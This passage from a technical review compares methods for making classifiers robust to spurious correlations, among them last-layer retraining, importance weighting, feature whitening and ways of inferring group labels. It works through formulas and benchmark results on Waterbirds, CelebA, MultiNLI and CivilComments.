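| | CelebA | 43.3% | 80.7% | 78.3% |
| | Coloured digits | 90.9% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Waterbirds | 88.0% | 91.6% | 92.4% |
| | CelebA | 41.9% | 88.1% | 87.0% |
| | CivilComments | 57.6% | 79.2% | 81.8% |
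| | MultiNLI | 64.6% | 68.3% | 70.8% |

Discarding data to balance the groups does slightly better on CelebA in both studies, while keeping the data does better on text and coloured digits. These gaps are at most 3 points. Kirichenko and colleagues found a 20-point gap on CelebA, but their comparison varied more than the balancing method. When LaBonte and colleagues varied only the balancing method, almost all of that gap disappeared.

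Welfert and colleagues also tested *mixup*, which averages the features of two examples that have the same label but different spurious features. It reached 90.0% on Waterbirds, 77.1% on CelebA and 93.8% on the digits, also close to the others.

A standard measure from survey statistics, the effective sample size, indicates how much upweighting can gain. For examples with weights $\omega_i$ it is

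$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i\omega_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i\omega_i^2}.$$

Weighting CelebA's 19,867 validation images to balance the groups gives an effective sample size of about 2,600, while subsampling leaves 728 images. Upweighting therefore uses 27 times as many images but has less than four times the effective size, because the few blond men still carry a quarter of the total weight. With $G$ groups, this advantage can't exceed a factor of $G$, and subsampling can recover part of it by averaging models fit to several random subsets.

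### How heavily to weight a rare class

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues argue in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts* (2024) that balancing weights, the natural choice when data are unlimited, are not the best choice for a finite set, because heavier weights on a few examples make the fitted classifier more variable. They treat the choice of weights as a trade-off between this variance and the bias that balancing removes. Their method optimizes the weights and the final layer together, and it significantly improved existing weighting schemes for last-layer retraining.

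*Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) gives an explicit formula for one simple case. Two classes make up shares $\pi_+$ (the rarer) and $\pi_-$ of the data. Features in each class follow a Gaussian distribution with unit variance in every direction, and the class means are $+\mu$ and $-\mu$. The final layer minimises the squared difference between score and label, without a penalty. The number of features $d$ and the number of examples $n$ are both very large, and their ratio $\delta=d/n$ lies between 0 and 1. This setup balances classes, not groups, so it has no spurious feature.

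Under these assumptions, both classes have the same error rate when each example of the rarer class has the weight

$$\tilde\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta},\qquad \delta<2\pi_+.$$

The first term is the usual balancing weight. The second is a correction for limited data, which vanishes when $\delta$ approaches 0 or the classes are equally common. The error rate of both classes is then

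$$Q\!\left(\frac{s^2\sqrt{1-\Delta}}{\sqrt{\Delta+s^2}}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\delta}{4\pi_+}+\frac{\delta}{4\pi_-}.$$

The signal strength is $s=\lVert\mu\rVert$, and $Q(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The quantity $\Delta$ is the number of features divided by the effective sample size under ordinary balancing weights. Downsampling gives the same error formula with $\Delta$ replaced by $\delta/(2\pi_+)$, the number of features divided by the number of remaining examples.

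Take 1,000 examples with 200 features, of which 200 examples belong to the rarer class, so that $\pi_+=0.2$ and $\delta=0.2$. The balancing weight is $0.8/0.2=4$, and the correction adds

$$(4-1)\times\frac{0.2}{0.4-0.2}=3,$$

which gives a weight of 7. The effective sample size is 640, so $\Delta=200/640\approx0.31$. Downsampling leaves 400 examples, and the corresponding ratio is 0.5. At signal strength 2, the error rate is about 5.5% with the weight of 7 and 9.1% with downsampling. A classifier that knew the class means exactly would have an error rate of 2.3%.

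The comparison with downsampling overstates the importance of the correction. The paper's equations also give the error for other weights. The table shows the worst-class error at signal strength 2 for the case above and for the same 1,000 examples with 350 features.

| Features per example ($\delta$) | No weighting | Weight 4 | Weight from the formula | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 9.4% | 5.7% | 5.5% (weight 7) | 9.1% |
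| 0.35 | 12.3% | 9.1% | 10.3% (weight 25) | 26.1% |

In the first row, the ordinary balancing weight gives nearly all of the improvement over downsampling, so most of the gain comes from keeping the data. Stromberg and colleagues describe a weight of 7 as far better than 4 for these values, but by their equations the difference is about 0.1 points.

In the second row, the formula's weight does worse than the ordinary one. Stromberg and colleagues proved that their weight is optimal only if raising it always lowers the error of the rarer class. That assumption fails here because the extra weight makes the classifier fit the noise in 200 rare examples, which eventually raises the error of both classes. They report the same problem in an appendix for classes that are far apart, where the best weight is smaller than $\tilde\rho$ and leaving the examples unweighted can work better than using the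 formula. The formula is therefore safest when $\delta$ is well below $2\pi_+$, but its correction is modest in that range.

If $\delta$ exceeds $2\pi_+$, meaning there are more than twice as many features as rare examples, no weight can make the two error rates equal, and the rarer class always has the higher one. Stromberg and colleagues conclude that the best weight is infinite, but this conclusion rests on the same assumption and can fail in the same way. With $\delta=0.5$ in the example above, their equations give an error of 13.5% at a weight of 4 and 14.4% in the limit of infinite weight. When rare examples are this scarce, a penalty or more data is likely to help more than a larger weight.

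### Tests of the formula on images

Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on features from a ResNet-34. One task was to recognise straight hair in CelebA, where 21% of the images show it. Another was to tell aeroplanes from trucks in CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, with aeroplanes as 9% of the data. They refitted the final layer with square loss on random subsets of the held-out data, ten times for each subset size.

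$\delta$ was calculated from the *effective dimension*, the number of directions needed to capture 99% of the variance, rather than the full number of features, because most features varied very little or moved together. The effective dimension was 3 for CelebA and 2 for CIFAR-10. With 20 images, the formula gives weights of about 5.3 and 21.5, compared with balancing weights of 3.8 and 10.1.

At that size, the formula's weight gave a clearly lower worst-class error on CelebA. It also did better on CIFAR-10, though those results were noisy because each subset had only one or two aeroplanes. On CelebA with 1,000 images, where the correction nearly vanishes, neither weight was quite the best, possibly because the validation and test images differ slightly. For deer and horses, the effective dimension was 9 and the rarer class made up 17% of the data. With 20 images, $\delta$ was therefore 0.45,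 above the limit of 0.34, and as the theory predicts, the two classes' error rates were not equal at any weight up to 60.

These tests used far fewer images than a typical refit. If CelebA's hair-colour task also has an effective dimension of about 3, then DFR's 728 balanced images give a $\delta$ of 0.004. At that value, the theory predicts almost no difference between discarding and upweighting, which is consistent with the small gaps in the benchmark results. With all 2,048 features, $\delta$ would be 2.8, which is outside the range the theory covers.

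### Whitening the features

Features can vary little along a direction that still contains the information separating the labels, so an effective dimension of 3 does not mean that a final layer can ignore nearly every other direction. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that the usual ways of fitting a linear classifier neglect these low-variance directions, and that this encourages reliance on spurious features.

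Let $u_k$ be the principal directions of the features, along which they are uncorrelated, and let $\sigma_k^2$ be the variance along each. Let $v_k=\sigma_k\,u_k^\top w$ be the change in score when an example moves by one standard deviation along $u_k$. If the features vary in every direction, the L2 penalty is proportional to

$$\lVert w\rVert^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\sigma_k^2}.$$

A direction with variance 25 therefore incurs only a 25th of the penalty that a direction with variance 1 does for the same effect on the score. If the background produces larger differences between feature vectors than the bird does, the penalty favours using the background. Weakening the penalty doesn't remove this preference. When the labels are separable, the solution approaches the maximum-margin classifier as the L2 penalty approaches zero. This classifier has the smallest $\lVert w\rVert^2$ among those that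 keep every example at a required distance from the boundary, so it favours the same directions.

*Whitening* replaces the features with

$$\tilde z_k=\frac{u_k^\top(z-\bar z)}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\bar z$ is the mean feature vector. The new features are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, so the penalty no longer favours any direction. Standardizing, which DFR does by default, also gives every feature a variance of 1, but leaves the correlations between features in place.

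The earlier example of entangled features, $z_1=b+3g$ and $z_2=b+g$, shows why the correlations matter. The score $(3z_2-z_1)/2$ isolates the bird $b$, and $(z_1-z_2)/2$ isolates the background $g$. On group-balanced data, these two scores have the following sums of squared weights.

| Preprocessing | Bird score | Background score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Standardizing | 7 | 3 |
| Whitening | 1 | 1 |

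Without preprocessing, the L2 penalty for using the bird is five times that for using the background. Standardizing the features lowers the ratio to 2.3, and whitening them makes the two penalties equal. In general, the L2 penalty on whitened features is proportional to the variance of the score, regardless of how the backbone mixes the information.

Holstege and colleagues first tested whitening on a plain linear probe. They fitted the probe to the training-set features with balanced labels and an L2 penalty. They chose the penalty strength by class-balanced validation accuracy, so the procedure needed no group labels. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over unprocessed features and by 23.6 points over standardized ones, so standardizing alone lowered it by about 10 points. Whitening also gave a significant gain on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI.

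Holstege and colleagues also measured the variance of the features along each classifier's weight vector. Without preprocessing, the probe's weights were aligned with the directions of largest variance, and whitening shifted them to directions with much smaller variance. The same shift occurred on MultiNLI but did not improve worst-group accuracy. They suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature there, and that a classifier may need it to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

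Whitening can also magnify noise on small sets, because some directions may seem almost constant only for lack of examples, and whitening divides by their tiny standard deviations. In simulations, plain whitening did badly when the number of noise features was close to the number of examples. Holstege and colleagues therefore adjust the estimated variances with shrinkage, a statistical method. On the real benchmarks, shrinkage made no significant difference.

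Whitening also cannot remove a spurious feature that is the better predictor in the data used for fitting. Holstege and colleagues used a synthetic model in which the core and spurious features are equally noisy, but only the core feature always follows the label. They proved that after whitening, the weights on these two features approach those that least squares would find with unlimited data. With the noise level from their simulations and a spurious feature that matches the label 90% of the time, the core feature influences the score about 46 times as much as the spurious one, whatever the spurious feature's scale. But in the earlier two-feature example, where the spurious feature was right 95% of the time and the core feature 90%, least squares with unlimited data would still rely more on the spurious one, and only changing the balance of the data would correct that.

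Whitening can be combined with a balanced refit. On Waterbirds, it improved worst-group accuracy for both DFR and AFR, which gives more weight to examples the original network did poorly on. On CelebA and MultiNLI, it made no significant difference to either method. It also lowered the MultiNLI result of NeuronTune, which removes features associated with errors, by 0.8 points. According to Holstege and colleagues, whitening did not help in these cases because the methods already relied much less on high-variance directions than the plain probe did.

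The gain from whitening may also depend on the amount of data. Their version of Waterbirds has a validation set as skewed as the training set, with only 13 waterbirds on land. Each DFR fit therefore used 52 images, with about 39 times as many features as images. The fits also used an L2 penalty instead of the original L1. With so few images, the penalty strongly influences which classifier DFR finds, so whitening has more to correct. The standard validation set allows ten times as many images per fit, so the gain there could be much smaller.

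## Whether group labels can be inferred instead of collected

DFR needs someone to label the spurious feature in each example it balances, which requires knowing in advance what that feature is. An ordinarily trained network may provide a substitute for these labels. It has a much higher error rate on minority examples, so its errors or low confidence could identify them. JTT uses this signal to train a second network, and several later methods use it to retrain only the final layer.

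### Weighting examples by the network's confidence

*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) proposed AFR, which gives more weight to examples that the original network predicts poorly.

1. Split the training set at random and train the whole network on 80% of it until it converges.
2. Run the other 20% through the network and record $\hat p_i$, the probability it assigns to the correct label of example $i$.
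3. Give each example a fixed weight $\mu_i\propto\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}$, where $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of examples with label $y$.
4. Refit the final layer on the weighted loss, with a penalty on its distance from the original final layer.

At $\gamma=0$ the weights only balance the labels, and a larger $\gamma$ shifts weight towards poorly predicted examples. Take a single label and $\gamma=4$, and suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.10 on minority examples and 0.95 on majority examples. Each minority example then weighs $e^{-0.4}/e^{-3.8}=e^{3.4}\approx30$ times as much as a majority example. If the minority makes up 5% of the examples, its share of the total weight is

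$$\frac{0.05\times30}{0.05\times30+0.95\times1}\approx61\%.$$

On Waterbirds, with $\gamma=4.4$, the two minority groups received 46% of the weight, although they make up 5% of the training images. Hill and colleagues credit this implicit balancing for AFR's gains.

The table lists worst-group accuracy, then mean accuracy. The CivilComments results are for the 16-group version of the dataset. The X-ray task is to detect pneumonia, and the spurious feature is which of two image collections the X-ray came from.

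| Benchmark | AFR | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.4% / 94.2% | 92.9% / 94.2% |
| CelebA | 82.0% / 91.3% | 88.3% / 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 73.4% / 81.4% | 74.7% / 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 68.7% / 89.8% | 70.1% / 87.2% |
| Chest X-rays | 56.0% / 70.1% | 59.8% / 64.2% |

AFR comes within 4 points of DFR on every dataset except CelebA. The Waterbirds result is better than it looks, because AFR refits on a fifth of the skewed training set, and that fifth contains only about 11 waterbirds on land. DFR had 133, from a set with evenly mixed backgrounds. AFR adds an average of 6% to ordinary training time, whereas JTT triples it.

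On CelebA, no value of $\gamma$ came close to balancing the groups. AFR raised the weight of the two groups with the lowest accuracy, blond men and a group 14 times larger, but the larger group received far more of the weight. When Qiu and colleagues used the true group labels to balance the weights on the same data, worst-group accuracy reached 86%. They also trained a neural network to balance the weights as well as it could using the class label and the original network's predictions, but it could not balance the groups either.

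A short calculation shows what balance would require. Within one label, let $m$ be the minority's share, and let $f_{\min}(p)$ and $f_{\text{maj}}(p)$ be the densities of the probability $p$ in the two groups. Among examples with a given $p$, the minority's share is

$$\frac{m\,f_{\min}(p)}{m\,f_{\min}(p)+(1-m)\,f_{\text{maj}}(p)}.$$

If the weights depend only on $p$ and the label, the minority's share of the total weight is a weighted average of its share of the examples at each value of $p$, so it can't exceed the largest of those shares. For the minority to receive half the weight, some value of $p$ must be at least $(1-m)/m$ times as common in the minority as in the majority, a factor of about 16 for blond men. Even if the network misclassifies blond men at a far higher rate than blond women, the misclassified women can still outnumber the misclassified men.

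### Choosing examples by error or disagreement

SELF, which LaBonte and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the class-balanced refit, selects a few examples instead of weighting all of them.

1. Score every example in half of the validation set. The score is either the network's loss on the example or the disagreement between two versions of the network, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predicted probabilities.
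2. Keep the 20, 100 or 500 examples with the highest scores and obtain their labels.
3. Continue training the existing final layer on these examples, with the labels balanced.

For disagreement, the second version is either a copy of the network saved 10%, 20% or 50% of the way through training, or the same network with dropout, which randomly switches off some inputs to its final layer. Neither option needs labels until step 2. LaBonte and colleagues say the method needs under 3% of the held-out labels. That is true of the four benchmarks combined, which use at most 2,000 of 74,355 examples, but on Waterbirds even 20 images are 3.3% of the 600 available.

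The argument for disagreement assumes that the two versions have the same features and the same total weight on the core feature $c$ and the spurious feature $s$, but split that weight differently. Moving an amount $\delta$ of weight from $c$ to $s$ changes an example's score by $\delta(s-c)$. This change is zero for a waterbird on water ($c=s=1$) and $-2\delta$ for a waterbird on land ($c=1$, $s=-1$). The two versions therefore disagree more on minority examples, whichever relies more on the background. LaBonte and colleagues prove a version of this for features of unequal strength, comparing a minority and a majority example that are otherwise alike.

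Selecting the early copy's errors also requires that copy to do worse on the minority than the final network does. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy instead fell during training. The table gives worst-group accuracies, using the four-group version of CivilComments.

| How SELF selects examples | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
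| Highest loss, trained network | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| Highest loss, early copy | 92.2% | 80.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Disagreement under dropout | 92.3% | 85.7% | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Disagreement with early copy | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| DFR, for comparison | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Selecting examples by disagreement with the early copy stays within about 3 points of DFR on all four benchmarks. But random selection, which uses no group information, also does well. It beats disagreement on CivilComments, and on CelebA it trails by less than the spread between its own runs. On CelebA it also beats the class-balanced refit on the whole held-out set, which reached 73.7%. One likely reason is that LaBonte and colleagues chose SELF's learning rate and number of examples by worst-group accuracy on the other half of the validation set, while the class-balanced refit had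 fixed settings. SELF also starts from the existing final layer instead of a new one.

The make-up of the selected sets raises the same doubt. On CelebA, blond men were 1% of the held-out data and 2% of the examples chosen by disagreement with the early copy. Selecting by the trained network's loss raised their share to 25%, yet the two methods had almost the same accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that the particular examples matter as well as the balance. Accuracy also depends on how disagreement is measured. Their theorem uses total variation distance, but using it instead of KL divergence lowered accuracy on CelebA from 83.9% to 72.9%.

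### Sampling and clustering by loss

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2024) introduces Environment-based Validation and Loss-based Sampling (EVaLS), a method meant to remove group labels from tuning as well.

1. Divide the validation set at random into a refitting half and a selection half.
2. In the refitting half, take the $k$ examples with the highest loss and the $k$ with the lowest loss for each label.
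3. Fit the final layer to these examples.
4. Split each label's examples in the selection half into two *environments*, using an existing algorithm that looks for a split under which the original network's predictions relate to the label as differently as possible.
5. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for several values of $k$ and other settings, and keep the final layer with the highest accuracy on its worst environment.

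High-loss examples stand in for the minority and low-loss examples for the majority. Ghaznavi and colleagues analyse when this can balance the groups exactly, assuming that the scores of the minority and majority within a label follow Gaussian distributions with means $\mu_{\min},\mu_{\text{maj}}$ and standard deviations $\sigma_{\min},\sigma_{\text{maj}}$. If the minority's scores are more spread out, suitable cut-offs always exist. If they are less spread out, a necessary condition is

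$$\frac{1-m}{m}\le\frac{\sigma_{\text{maj}}}{\sigma_{\min}}\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_{\text{maj}}-\mu_{\min})^2}{2(\sigma_{\text{maj}}^2-\sigma_{\min}^2)}\right).$$

This is the condition derived above for AFR, with the largest ratio of two Gaussian densities on the right-hand side. With $\sigma_{\min}=1$, $\sigma_{\text{maj}}=1.5$ and means 2 apart, the minority must make up at least 12% of the examples with its label, but only 1.8% if the means are 3 apart. Loss therefore works best as a signal when the network treats the groups very differently.

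EVaLS reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.4% on Waterbirds, 85.3% on CelebA and 82.1% on UrbanCars. Tuning it on true groups instead gave 89.4%, 84.6% and 83.5%, so the inferred environments were nearly as useful. Ghaznavi and colleagues didn't apply the full method to text because the environments barely differed there. The minority's share differed between the two environments by an average of 28.7 percentage points in the datasets with strong spurious correlations, but by only 0.8 among toxic comments and by 1 to 2 in two of MultiNLI's three labels.

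Groups can also be inferred by clustering a network's features. An earlier method, GEORGE, clusters the features of an ordinarily trained network, then trains to improve performance on the worst cluster. According to *Label Efficient Group Robustness via Out of Distribution Concept Curation* (2024), GEORGE works on simple inputs such as coloured digits but much less well on faces, where the clusters are less distinct. In *LACER*, Rastogi and Kirichenko (2025) use both features and loss. They cluster the validation set's features, weighting by loss so that under-represented groups form their own clusters, and refit using the clusters as group labels. They report accuracy comparable to refitting with true group labels on several image benchmarks, without using any group labels for fitting or tuning. Using features could in principle avoid AFR's limit on CelebA, since a blond man and a blond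 woman with the same loss can still have different features.

*Robustness Beyond Known Groups with Low-rank Adaptation* (2026) also combines loss with features but skips the grouping step. It gives high-loss examples more weight, finds the main directions in feature space associated with the errors, and corrects the network's scores along those directions.

### Removing features that are active in errors

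Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, use the errors to judge features instead of examples. For each feature $i$ and label $y$, they compare its typical strength in wrong and right predictions:

$$\delta_i^y=\operatorname{median}\bigl(|z_i|:\text{misclassified}\bigr)-\operatorname{median}\bigl(|z_i|:\text{correctly classified}\bigr),$$

taking both medians over examples with label $y$. Suppose a feature responds to land. Misclassified waterbirds are mostly on land and correctly classified ones mostly on water, so $\delta$ is positive. NeuronTune sets every feature with a positive $\delta$ for any label to zero and refits the final layer with balanced labels. It repeats both steps and keeps the version with the largest sum of $|\delta_i^y|$, on the reasoning that a large sum means the useful and harmful features are easy to tell apart.

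| Data for judging features | Data for the refit | Features removed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Training | yes | 92.2% | 83.1% | 72.1% | 82.4% |
| Validation | Training | no | 82.7% | 53.9% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| Training | Training | yes | 78.0% | 58.5% | 42.0% | 80.0% |
| Half of validation | Half of validation | yes | 92.5% | 87.3% | 72.5% | 82.7% |

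The method in the last row uses no group labels, yet it slightly exceeds LaBonte and colleagues' DFR results on all four benchmarks. Removing features brings large gains on every benchmark except CivilComments. The paper also lists NeuronTune's CivilComments result beside AFR's 68.7%, but AFR's figure is for 16 groups and NeuronTune's appears to be for four, so NeuronTune's 14-point lead is weak evidence that it is the better method.

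Only removing the marked features completely seems to work. On CelebA, shrinking them to 20% of their strength gave 71.5%, about the same as leaving them alone (73.0%). This makes sense because a refit can undo the shrinking by multiplying the corresponding weights by five.

Zheng and colleagues also prove, for a linear model, that the procedure brings the weights closer to those of an unbiased classifier. But the proof assumes that every feature responds about equally to the core and spurious parts of the input. Any weighted sum of such features also responds about equally to both parts, so on a minority example the two nearly cancel and the score is close to zero. The theorem therefore can't explain accuracies of 80% or 90% on minority groups, and the support for NeuronTune has to come from its experiments.

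### Using inferred groups to train the backbone

ProME, an August 2026 method from Wang and colleagues, uses inferred groups earlier, while the backbone is still training. After some ordinary training, it computes the cosine similarity between each example's feature vector and the average vector for each of the two labels. The difference between the similarity for the example's own label and that for the other label is its *prototype margin*. ProME splits the training set at the median margin and continues training with penalties that encourage equal performance on both halves. It then fits a group-balanced final layer to several saved versions of the backbone, as described earlier.

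Selecting the half of the data with the lowest margins can at most double the share of minority examples. If they are 5% of the data, they make up only 10% of that half even when it contains all of them. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, examples that break the spurious association made up 68% of the low-margin half and 1% of the other half. But these figures imply that over a third of all examples in that experiment broke the association, far more than in Waterbirds.

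ProME reaches 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on the 16-group version of CivilComments. Wang and colleagues compared taking the margins from the network as it trained with taking them from a separate frozen network. Before the final refit, margins from the training network gave 78.9%, against 69.0% for the frozen one. After the refit, the results were nearly equal, at 90.3% and 90.6%. The quality of the inferred groups evidently matters much less once true group labels are available for the final layer.

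The table compares the methods by the group labels they use. All need class labels, though SELF's disagreement version needs them only for the held-out examples it selects.

| Method | Signal | Group labels for fitting | Group labels for tuning | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | none | validation set | validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| AFR | low probability of the correct label | none | validation set | 90.4% | 82.0% |
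| SELF | disagreement with an early copy | none | half of validation set | 93.0% | 83.9% |
| EVaLS | highest and lowest loss | none | none | 88.4% | 85.3% |
| LACER | clusters weighted by loss | none | none | – | – |
| NeuronTune | features active in errors | none | none | 92.2% | 83.1% |
| ProME | prototype margin | validation set, for the final layer | validation set | 93.1% | 89.3% |

### Whether high loss marks minority examples

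Most of these methods depend on the network doing badly on minority examples because it relies on the spurious feature. But examples can have a high loss for other reasons, the simplest being a wrong label. If 2% of the examples in the earlier AFR calculation with $\gamma=4$ are majority images with the wrong label, and the network gives that label a probability of 0.05, they receive 23% of the total weight and the minority's share falls from 61% to 47%. A larger $\gamma$ makes this worse. At $\gamma=10$, the mislabelled 2% receive 40% of the weight.

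Label errors can also make a selection method look better than it is. If a landbird on land is mislabeled "waterbird", the benchmark counts it as a waterbird on land, which is a minority group. A method that selects it then appears to have found a minority example. Waterbirds contains some wrong labels, and LaBonte and colleagues used the uncorrected version, as most papers do.

Selecting hard examples causes similar problems. When SELF selected examples by the trained network's loss, the finetuned final layer classified under 1% of them correctly on CivilComments and MultiNLI. LaBonte and colleagues infer that no final layer could fit these examples without different features. This version still reached 72.2% on MultiNLI, above their DFR result, so the improvement can't have come from learning to classify the selected examples. On CivilComments it fell to 62.7%, almost 18 points below random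 selection.

A network that fits all its training examples gives little signal about which ones belong to minority groups. It might assign a probability of 0.98 to the correct label of a minority example and 1.00 to that of a majority example. With $\gamma=4$, AFR would then give the minority example only 8% more weight. AFR avoids this by computing its weights on a fifth of the training set that the network was not trained on. Judging features on training data instead of validation data lowered NeuronTune's score by 14 points on Waterbirds, 25 on CelebA and 30 on MultiNLI.

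The most serious failure occurs when the network relies mainly on the core feature. In the two-feature example with the accuracies swapped, the core feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and the spurious feature 90%. Ordinary training then produces a classifier that follows the core feature, gets 95% of every group right, and errs exactly on the examples whose core feature is misleading. If a method gives these errors half of the total weight, the core feature agrees with the label only half the time in the reweighted data, so the classifier's weight on it becomes $\ln(0.5/0.5)=0$. The spurious feature keeps its weight of $\ln 9\approx2.20$, and minority accuracy falls from 95% to zero.

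Nothing in the images and class labels distinguishes this case from the original one, because the two differ only in which feature a person regards as relevant. Ghaznavi and colleagues accept that spurious features can't be identified without extra information, and describe their aim as correcting whatever shortcut a trained network relies on. In practice, the methods treat this shortcut as spurious. That is a reasonable guess for the usual benchmarks, which researchers chose because ordinary training fails on them. Qiu and colleagues report that AFR does no harm on data without known spurious features, which suggests that its penalty and tuning prevent the extreme outcome above.

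### Tuning on group-labelled data

AFR and SELF need no group labels for fitting, but their developers chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. JTT also relies on group labels for tuning, and its accuracy fell sharply when Liu and colleagues tuned it for average accuracy instead. Zheng and colleagues tested a less drastic change, tuning AFR and JTT for worst-class accuracy. The table compares their results with the published ones and includes EVaLS, which uses inferred environments.

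| Method | Criterion without group labels | Waterbirds, with / without group labels | CelebA, with / without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | worst class | 86.7% / 84.2% | 81.1% / 52.3% |
| AFR | worst class | 90.4% / 89.0% | 82.0% / 68.7% |
| NeuronTune | worst class | – / 91.8% | – / 83.0% |
| EVaLS | worst inferred environment | 89.4% / 88.4% | 84.6% / 85.3% |

On CelebA, AFR loses 13 points and JTT loses 29. Worst-class accuracy is a poor guide there because men make up 6% of the blond people, so a 10-point gain on blond men raises accuracy on the blond class by 0.6 points. The Waterbirds figures hardly change, but the Waterbirds validation set splits each label evenly between backgrounds, so worst-class accuracy already weights minority and majority examples equally. Waterbirds therefore can't show whether a method works without group labels.

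Tuning can work with very few labels. On Waterbirds, AFR achieved nearly its full gain when Qiu and colleagues tuned it on 0.5% of the validation set, or five images, while DFR fitted to the same five images did worse than ordinary training. SELF kept most of its accuracy with 1% of the labels. Someone with only a handful of group labels should therefore probably use them to tune AFR or SELF rather than to fit DFR.

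They are weaker evidence that the tuning works. More than half of all random samples of five Waterbirds validation images contain no waterbird on land. As with SELF's tiny CelebA sample, it is more likely that the settings matter little within the range searched, and someone had to choose that range. AFR shows that such checks can be incomplete. Qiu and colleagues found that its CelebA accuracy stayed almost constant as $\gamma$ varied, but accuracy fell by 13 points when Zheng and colleagues tuned AFR on the worst class. Something other than $\gamma$, such as the penalty strength or the stopping point, was presumably responsible.

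The advantage also disappears as more group labels become available. On CelebA, DFR fitted to half of the validation set did 3 points better than SELF tuned on the other half, which supports Kirichenko and colleagues' advice to use group labels for fitting.

Another approach is to build a substitute for the group labels, as EVaLS does with its environments and NeuronTune with its sum of scores. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) does this for a method that finetunes the whole network. It pretrains a network without labels, adds a classifier on top, and uses that classifier's predictions in place of the spurious feature. It also uses these predictions to choose settings and decide when to stop training. All such substitutes depend on the assumptions behind the signal they use, as EVaLS's failure to find useful environments in text shows.

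Incomplete group labels can be misleading. Ghaznavi and colleagues built images that each join a photo to a red or green picture of a digit or a piece of clothing. The picture's type and colour were both correlated with the label, but the researchers recorded only the type. When colour matched the label 95% of the time, DFR balanced by type alone scored about 35 points lower than DFR balanced by both. EVaLS did better than DFR balanced by type alone, and better than its own variant tuned on the known groups. If a team suspects it has missed a spurious feature, a method that needs no group labels may therefore be safer than balancing the ones it knows about.

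### What a fair comparison would require

The published results don't establish which label-free method is best. The studies differed in tuning and held-out data, and used separately trained backbones. The CelebA test set also has only 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 85% on that group has a standard error of 2.7 points from the choice of test images alone. AFR, SELF, EVaLS and NeuronTune are within 3.3 points of one another on CelebA.

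A fair test would give every method the same trained backbones, the same held-out examples with class labels, and the same number of settings to try. The held-out data should be a random sample of the skewed training distribution, which rules out the standard Waterbirds validation set. Experimenters should fix the rule for choosing settings, the stopping point, and the search range in advance, and use group labels only for the final test.

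Comparisons should include two simple baselines, a class-balanced refit and SELF with random selection, tuned in the same way as the other methods. They should also test DFR with several numbers of labeled examples per group, such as 5, 20 and 100, to measure how many group labels a method saves in practice. At least one dataset should have no strong spurious feature, and another should have a core feature that ordinary training already relies on more heavily, to show how much harm the methods do when their assumption is wrong.

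The test would also need datasets that were not used to develop the methods. For years, researchers have compared versions of these methods by worst-group accuracy on the same few benchmarks. NeuronTune, for example, keeps a default threshold of zero because it works well in practice. That default may therefore already reflect group labels, even though the method never uses them.

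## How the refit performs beyond the standard benchmarks

The four standard benchmarks each have one known spurious feature, and their training sets contain some examples of every group. Many real tasks lack one or both of these properties. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on the four benchmarks and eight other datasets, training over 10,000 models.

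"Change is Hard: A Closer Look at Subpopulation Shift" distinguishes four ways in which training data can differ from test data. One is spurious correlation, as in Waterbirds. In *class imbalance*, a label is rare in training. In *attribute imbalance*, an attribute, such as a type of background or a group of patients, is rare regardless of the label. In *attribute generalization*, the test data have attributes that never occur in training. A dataset can have several of these at once.

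Yang and colleagues balanced the data for the backbone and for the classifier separately, and averaged the results over datasets with the same dominant type of shift. Balancing the classifier's data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points for spurious correlations and 11.9 for class imbalance, made no difference to it for attribute imbalance, and lowered it by 0.4 points for attribute generalization. Balancing the backbone's data helped only with attribute imbalance, and only by 1.1 points. They conclude that ordinary training produces good enough features for some shifts but not for others.

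The table lists worst-group accuracies on the eight less familiar datasets. No method had group labels here, so "DFR" in this comparison is actually a class-balanced refit.

| Dataset | Kinds of shift | Ordinary training | Whole network, balanced labels | Class-balanced refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | spurious | 82.1% | 81.0% | 81.4% |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | spurious, class, attribute | 50.1% | 55.0% | 60.8% |
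| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | class, attribute | 41.7% | 74.3% | 75.8% |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | class | 80.4% | 82.6% | 80.2% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | attribute | 68.6% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| NICO++ (photos) | class, attribute, unseen | 35.0% | 30.6% | 38.0% |
| ImageNetBG (changed backgrounds) | unseen | 76.8% | 77.7% | 74.4% |
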